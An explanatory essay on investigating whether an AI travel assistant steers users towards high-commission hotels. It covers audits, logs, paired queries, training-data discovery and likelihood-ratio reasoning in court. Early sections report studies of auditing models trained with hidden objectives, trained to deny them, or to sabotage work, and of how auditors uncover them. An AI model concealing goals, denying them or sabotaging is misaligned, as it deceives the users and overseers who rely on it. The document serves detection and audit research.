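Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, analysed the model's internal activity and tried to trick it into revealing the objective. Because only one team had restricted access, its failure may reflect a difference in skill rather than access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so it is also unclear which mattered more.

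AI agents have since replayed the game, which allows many more attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. Anthropic also developed the agents on this game, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

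*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble commercial steering, such as a subtle bias towards self-promotion. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool had a second model write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. None of the tools searched the training data.

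The agent's success rate varied widely with how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. A travel assistant might also learn from example conversations, but a company wouldn't necessarily train it to deny anything.

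Someone investigating steering has two advantages over these agents. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the investigator can use a current model, which would probably do better. The investigator also starts with a specific suspicion and a list of favoured items. This helps because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the difficult part was often thinking of the right hypothesis, while checking whether the evidence fits one is easy.

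Automated audits can also miss rare behaviour when they average scores across many conversations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The human found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores for strange or harmful behaviour. If the travel assistant steers users in only 1% of conversations, an investigator should read the most suspicious conversations instead of relying on the average score.

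Some of that rare behaviour may depend on a trigger, such as a user mentioning a business trip. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to elicit such behaviour without knowing the trigger, by lightly retraining a copy of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have yet to compare it with other auditing methods. The developer would have to run it, and any preference it revealed would need to be confirmed on the original model, since users never saw the retrained copy.

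## Combining the evidence in one investigation

Training data can suggest why a model favors certain hotels, but it can't show what users saw and rarely shows what managers knew. The other methods have gaps too, so an investigator will usually need several methods to cover the four claims in an accusation of steering.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Claims it can support | Deployer's best reply |
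|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Subpoena or discovery | Months of reading, little computing | Knowledge, with clues about cause | Staff discussed it, but the product never changed |
| Logs | Subpoena or discovery, with privacy protections | Weeks of analysis, often after a long dispute over the sample | Departure and direction; cause if a commission changed on a known date | Favoured hotels are better in ways the log doesn't record |
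| Black-box audit | An ordinary account | Days or weeks | Departure; direction if the auditor knows the favoured items; rarely cause | The auditor's queries don't represent real users |
| Counterfactual queries | A preserved copy, run by the company's staff | A few days once the copy exists | Direction and cause | The copy isn't the product people used |
| Training-data discovery | Records from the deployer and often the developer | Highest, especially with retraining | How a preference entered the model; sometimes knowledge | The same data could have produced a neutral model |

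Evidence from one method often answers an objection to another. If the travel company says that staff discussed favouring partner hotels but never did it, investigators can test that with paired queries. If it says that the preserved copy differs from the live assistant, they can check by replaying logged searches. Paired queries also answer the claim that favoured hotels are better in unrecorded ways, because the same hotels are available for both queries in a pair.

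### How far queries alone can go

Published guidance differs on how much an auditor can learn by querying a model without seeing inside it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that this black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the random starting point, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves. But they accept that an auditor can't learn what the developers intended from queries alone.

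Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can examine a system much more closely if, as well as querying it, they can see its weights, or "outside-the-box" material such as code, documentation and internal test results. They also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

The two positions are compatible in a steering case. Subpoena-level access includes outside-the-box material and some supervised queries, but not free use of the weights. Lack of free access to the weights matters most when a preference came from training, as in the hidden-objectives study, where only the teams with the weights and data succeeded.

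Black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the deployed product and the company doesn't treat the auditor differently from other users. Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the match is guaranteed without these conditions.

Guides to platform audits mostly cover code and outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six methods: code audits, user surveys, scraping, API audits, simulated users and data donated by real users. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide 2023* has a similar list for outside groups. Neither list includes reading contracts or email, though that is usually how an investigator learns which items are favoured and what staff knew.

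### What to do first

An investigator should audit the live product before the company knows about the investigation. Once a demand letter arrives, the company can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company can then query the old version. An early audit can also supply the facts that a private plaintiff needs to open discovery.

The audit should be short because many companies delete logs on a schedule. If the travel company keeps logs for 90 days, it will delete the oldest six weeks of them during a six-week audit.

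The preservation demand comes next, and the auditor should keep sending queries after it goes out. If the assistant stops favouring high-commission hotels that week, the investigator should ask what changed. An unrelated update could be the cause, but the dated settings should show whether it was.

The demand should cover every version of the model, prompt and settings, along with the record of changes. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, could not confirm that users' controls over their recommendations had worked throughout the audit period, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system. TikTok was paying KPMG for that audit, so an investigator the company sees as an opponent should expect more difficulty. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), it is an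 open question whether the act's audit tools can reach the underlying systems at all.

Investigators start with the documents because they can't test the logs for favouritism without knowing which hotels the company may be favouring. The statistician needs only the contracts and commission rates to identify those hotels, and probably shouldn't read the emails. A statistician who has read that a manager wanted to "lift partner share" may keep adjusting the analysis until it shows a lift.

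The logs then help the investigator make good use of a limited number of supervised queries, because they contain real searches, including close decisions between a favoured hotel and a rival. Cen and Alur note that an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers is more likely to find a problem. The investigator could use 50 pairs to explore which price gaps matter, then run the main test on 200 new pairs.

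Investigators should normally leave training data until last. It is expensive to examine, companies guard it closely, and it can't establish how the finished model behaves. It is worth pursuing if the two sides still disagree about the cause, for example because the logged recommendations are skewed towards high-commission hotels but hiding the commissions from the model doesn't change what it recommends. The reward definition is an exception, since it is short enough to request with the first documents. The preservation demand should cover the rest of the training data from the start.

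The investigator should plan these steps together. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter in the US judges' manual on scientific evidence, suggests that pretrial procedures could require each side to specify its study design and analysis before collecting data. A testifying expert can also expect to be asked which other analyses they tried and what the results were. So if two earlier audits found nothing, the investigator should disclose them along with the third audit.

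### Turning the evidence into odds

Suppose the travel-assistant investigation produces three results. In a June email, a manager asked engineers to show the model each hotel's commission in order to "lift partner share". In 200 paired queries, the assistant named a favoured hotel 57% of the time when the model was shown the commissions and 49% of the time when it was not. In the logs, users booked favoured hotels less often than other hotels the assistant had named first.

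Likelihood ratios are one way to combine these results. As Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, explain, the ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds form of Bayes' theorem is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The claim here is that commissions cause the assistant to recommend hotels that are worse for users. The figures in the table are illustrative.

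| Evidence | Probability if the company steers | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| The shift in paired queries | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| The lower bookings in the logs | 60% | 20% | 3 |

Suppose the investigator put the odds at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) after the outside audit but before receiving anything from the company. The new odds are

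(1/4) × 6 × 8 × 3 = 36

or 36 to 1, which is a probability of 36/37, or about 97%.

The p-value of 0.007 for the paired queries accounts only for random variation. The 10% in the table also accounts for mistakes in the test, such as the unnoticed errors that Maier and colleagues made in their replication, which is why the ratio is only 8.

The p-value also doesn't mean there is a 0.7% chance that the company is innocent. That mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) includes a worked example. In Fenton and Neil's version, a partial DNA profile from a crime scene matches Fred, and 1 in 100 people would match it. Fred lives on an island with 1,000 other people, so about ten of them match too. Without other evidence, the chance that the DNA came from Fred is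 therefore about 1 in 11, not 99%.

The probability in the "doesn't steer" column has to account for every innocent explanation. Suppose the log result would occur at 2% of honest companies whose assistants have no bias, but at 62% of those whose assistants overrate famous chains that also pay high commissions. If 30% of honest companies have such an assistant, the probability across all honest companies is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 62% = 20%. With a 60% probability of the same result at companies that steer, the ratio is 60/20, or 3. An expert who compared steering only with unbiased assistants would get 60/2, or 30.

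Kaye and Stern describe a court case that raised this problem, in which a casino sued its insurer over alleged theft by employees. Its craps tables had kept 6% of the money over 18 months, instead of the expected 20%. Chance couldn't explain the gap, but the court found that other kinds of cheating could, and the casino hadn't shown that its employees were responsible.

A defendant also needs evidence for its innocent explanation. In a sex discrimination case against Sears, surveys and testimony supported the company's claim that women were less interested in certain sales jobs, and the government lost. In a case against General Telephone, a similar claim without evidence was not enough to rebut the statistics. The travel company should likewise have to provide evidence if it claims that its partners are better hotels.

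Each ratio also has to concern the same claim. The email might be 50 times as likely when managers wanted to steer users as when they didn't. But attempts can fail, so the email is weaker evidence that the assistant actually steered anyone, and the calculation should use only the smaller ratio for that claim.

### When two results share a flaw

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. In Fenton and Neil's example, a DNA match has a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness a ratio of 5, for a combined ratio of 500. If the witness already knew about the match, the witness's ratio falls to 3 and the combined ratio to 300.

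The travel company's logs and paired queries could also share a flaw. Suppose the same language model labelled the answers in both, and counted a hotel as recommended whenever the answer called it a partner. If the assistant said that hotel B was a partner but recommended hotel A, the label would wrongly show B as recommended. In the paired queries, such labels would exaggerate the effect of revealing the commissions. In the logs, favoured hotels would appear to get few bookings after the assistant named them first, when in many cases it had named another hotel first.

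The ratio of 8 already allows for the risk of such a mistake in the queries. If the same mistake would also produce the log result, the logs add almost nothing, and the odds are

(1/4) × 6 × 8 = 12

or 12 to 1 (about 92%). If someone confirms the mistake and nobody can redo the labels, the investigator has to drop both results. The email alone gives odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%). Reading a few hundred answers by hand is a cheap way to find out which figure applies.

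Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study the causes of disease. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated and ideally point in opposite directions. For example, an analysis of the travel company's logs that adjusts for past bookings may understate favouritism, because past steering would have increased those bookings. An analysis without the adjustment may overstate it if the favoured hotels were popular for good reasons. If both analyses show a similar degree of favouritism, neither bias is a good explanation for it.

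Lawlor and colleagues warn against treating several statistical adjustments of the same data as independent evidence. For example, if the log has no field for noise, neither matching similar hotels nor running a regression will show which ones are quiet. *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that errors in one data source can bias several methods in the same direction. It is therefore best to choose complementary methods at the start, as *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends, instead of picking out results that agree once the analyses are done.

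### Why the ratios are hard to defend in court

Nobody has measured how often companies that steer their recommendations write emails about partner share. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, objects to an expert who estimated that some evidence in a murder case was five times as likely if the defendant was guilty: "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Small disagreements about each ratio also multiply when the ratios are combined. Halving all three travel-assistant ratios lowers the odds from 36:1 to 4.5:1 (a probability of 82%), while doubling them raises the odds to 288:1.

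The starting odds are just as hard to justify. If they are 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 4, the same evidence gives a probability of about 88%. Published studies can't settle the starting odds, partly because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, most research on recommendations by language models tests APIs instead of consumer products and uses queries written by researchers.

Judges have often rejected such calculations. According to Meester, Dutch courts dismissed at least five reports in a few years that applied them to a whole case. In the English case R v T, a footwear expert used a likelihood ratio to assess whether the defendant's trainers left marks at a crime scene. According to the Open University, damage visible in the marks didn't match the trainers, but the expert treated it as neutral. The appeal judges overturned the conviction and strongly criticised the use of likelihood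 ratios. *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* (2012) argues in response that the framework is a form of logic and doesn't itself depend on databases or statistical models.

In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the English Court of Appeal considered whether an electrician's cigarette or a faulty cable had caused a fire at a recycling centre. The judges warned of "pseudo-mathematics" and rejected giving each possible cause a percentage. A court should instead consider the evidence as a whole, including its gaps, and ask whether the case for believing an explanation is stronger than the case for not believing it.

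Meester still uses Bayesian reasoning to help courts with the logic of a case, but gives numbers only when they are well founded. An investigator can do the same. The calculation is useful for deciding what to check next, such as the shared labels, even if it never appears in a report.

The investigator can report the travel-assistant finding without likelihood ratios. Commissions probably changed what the assistant recommended, because it named favoured hotels more often when it could see the commissions. The logs suggest that it ranked those hotels higher than their appeal to users warranted, and the email shows that a manager wanted this.

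The report can also estimate the harm. An eight-point effect would change 80,000 recommendations in a million comparable searches. If 4% of those lead to a booking that costs the user $10 more, users lose about $32,000. The test's confidence interval gives a range of about $10,000 to $54,000 for that loss. At $12 per booking, the company gains about $38,000.

### Intent without a measurable effect

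Suppose the email exists, but the paired queries produce 12 switches towards favoured hotels and 12 away. The estimated net effect is zero, with a margin of error of almost five percentage points. The instruction may have failed, as a similar one did in Li's tests with simulated shoppers. Or the investigator may have tested the wrong version, or removed only one of two commercial terms that had the same effect. The assistant could also be steering by describing favoured hotels more warmly, rather than by choosing them more often.

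If further tests detect no effect, the investigator can report that result with its margin of error and say that the company tried to steer its users, but cannot claim that users received worse recommendations.

Whether the company broke a promise depends on how the promise was worded. Finding commissions in the model's input disproves "our assistant never sees commissions", but a failed attempt to steer recommendations isn't enough to disprove "commissions never affect our recommendations". A kickback case may not require any effect on recommendations, as with Practice Fusion.

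### An effect without a sign of intent

A company can also change its recommendations in ways nobody planned. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019.

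If the paired queries show that commissions affect the travel assistant's choices, the investigator may say the commissions caused the effect, even if no email mentions it. US deception law doesn't require intent. But the investigator may not say that managers planned the effect or knew about it. If the company leaves the assistant unchanged after receiving the results, it can no longer say it didn't know.

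A gap that appears only in the logs supports less. Ruling out fame, price and location does not prove that commissions caused the gap, even if the investigator can think of no other cause. *Nulty* discusses a similar problem in the case of the Popi M, a ship that sank in calm seas. The trial judge effectively ruled out the main alternative and accepted that the ship had probably hit a submarine, despite finding that very improbable. The House of Lords held that the judge should have found the owners' case not proved, since nobody could examine the wreck and the list of possible causes might be incomplete. Similarly, the investigator may report that the assistant leans towards favoured hotels for an unknown reason, and can then make a good case for seeing the training data.

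### A null result from a small audit

Suppose an auditor asks 200 independent questions before a hotel chain starts advertising and 200 afterwards, and finds no significant difference. If advertising had raised the chain's share of recommendations from 20% to 25%, an audit of this size would have had only a 22% chance of detecting the increase. Kaye and Stern say such a result is better described as "inconclusive rather than negative".

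A null result from the audit is only weak evidence against a five-point effect. The audit would find nothing 78% of the time if there was such an effect and 95% of the time if there was none, so the likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.95, or 0.82. An investigator who gave the effect a 20% probability before the audit should now give it 17%. With 1,100 questions in each period, the chance of detecting the effect would be 80%, and a null result would lower the probability from 20% to about 5%.

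Liu's *TourMart* test with a second simulated traveller reached significance with 270 pairs but not with 143, although the estimated effect was about the same (3.0 and 3.5 percentage points). Investigators should still fix the sample size in advance, because adding pairs until a result becomes significant makes false alarms more likely.

A faulty test can also produce a null result. Liu therefore checked the assistant's messages for problems before interpreting the effect, and found that one model refused or hedged in 55.9% of them. A test is unlikely to detect steering if the assistant barely recommends anything.

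The auditor of the hotel chain can report that the audit found no effect and could have reliably detected only a large one, such as a rise from 20% to about 32%. The company cannot cite the audit as proof that its assistant is neutral. Cen and Alur explain that a test that presumes compliance can never confirm it with statistical significance. Such a test also gives the company little reason to hand over more data, because the auditor has to prove a violation.

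A regulator could reverse that presumption, as the EU partly does by requiring gatekeepers to demonstrate compliance. The travel company would then have to show that any effect of commissions is smaller than some limit. If the limit were two percentage points and random variation still changed the answer in 16% of pairs, the company would need about 1,500 pairs, even if the measured effect were zero.
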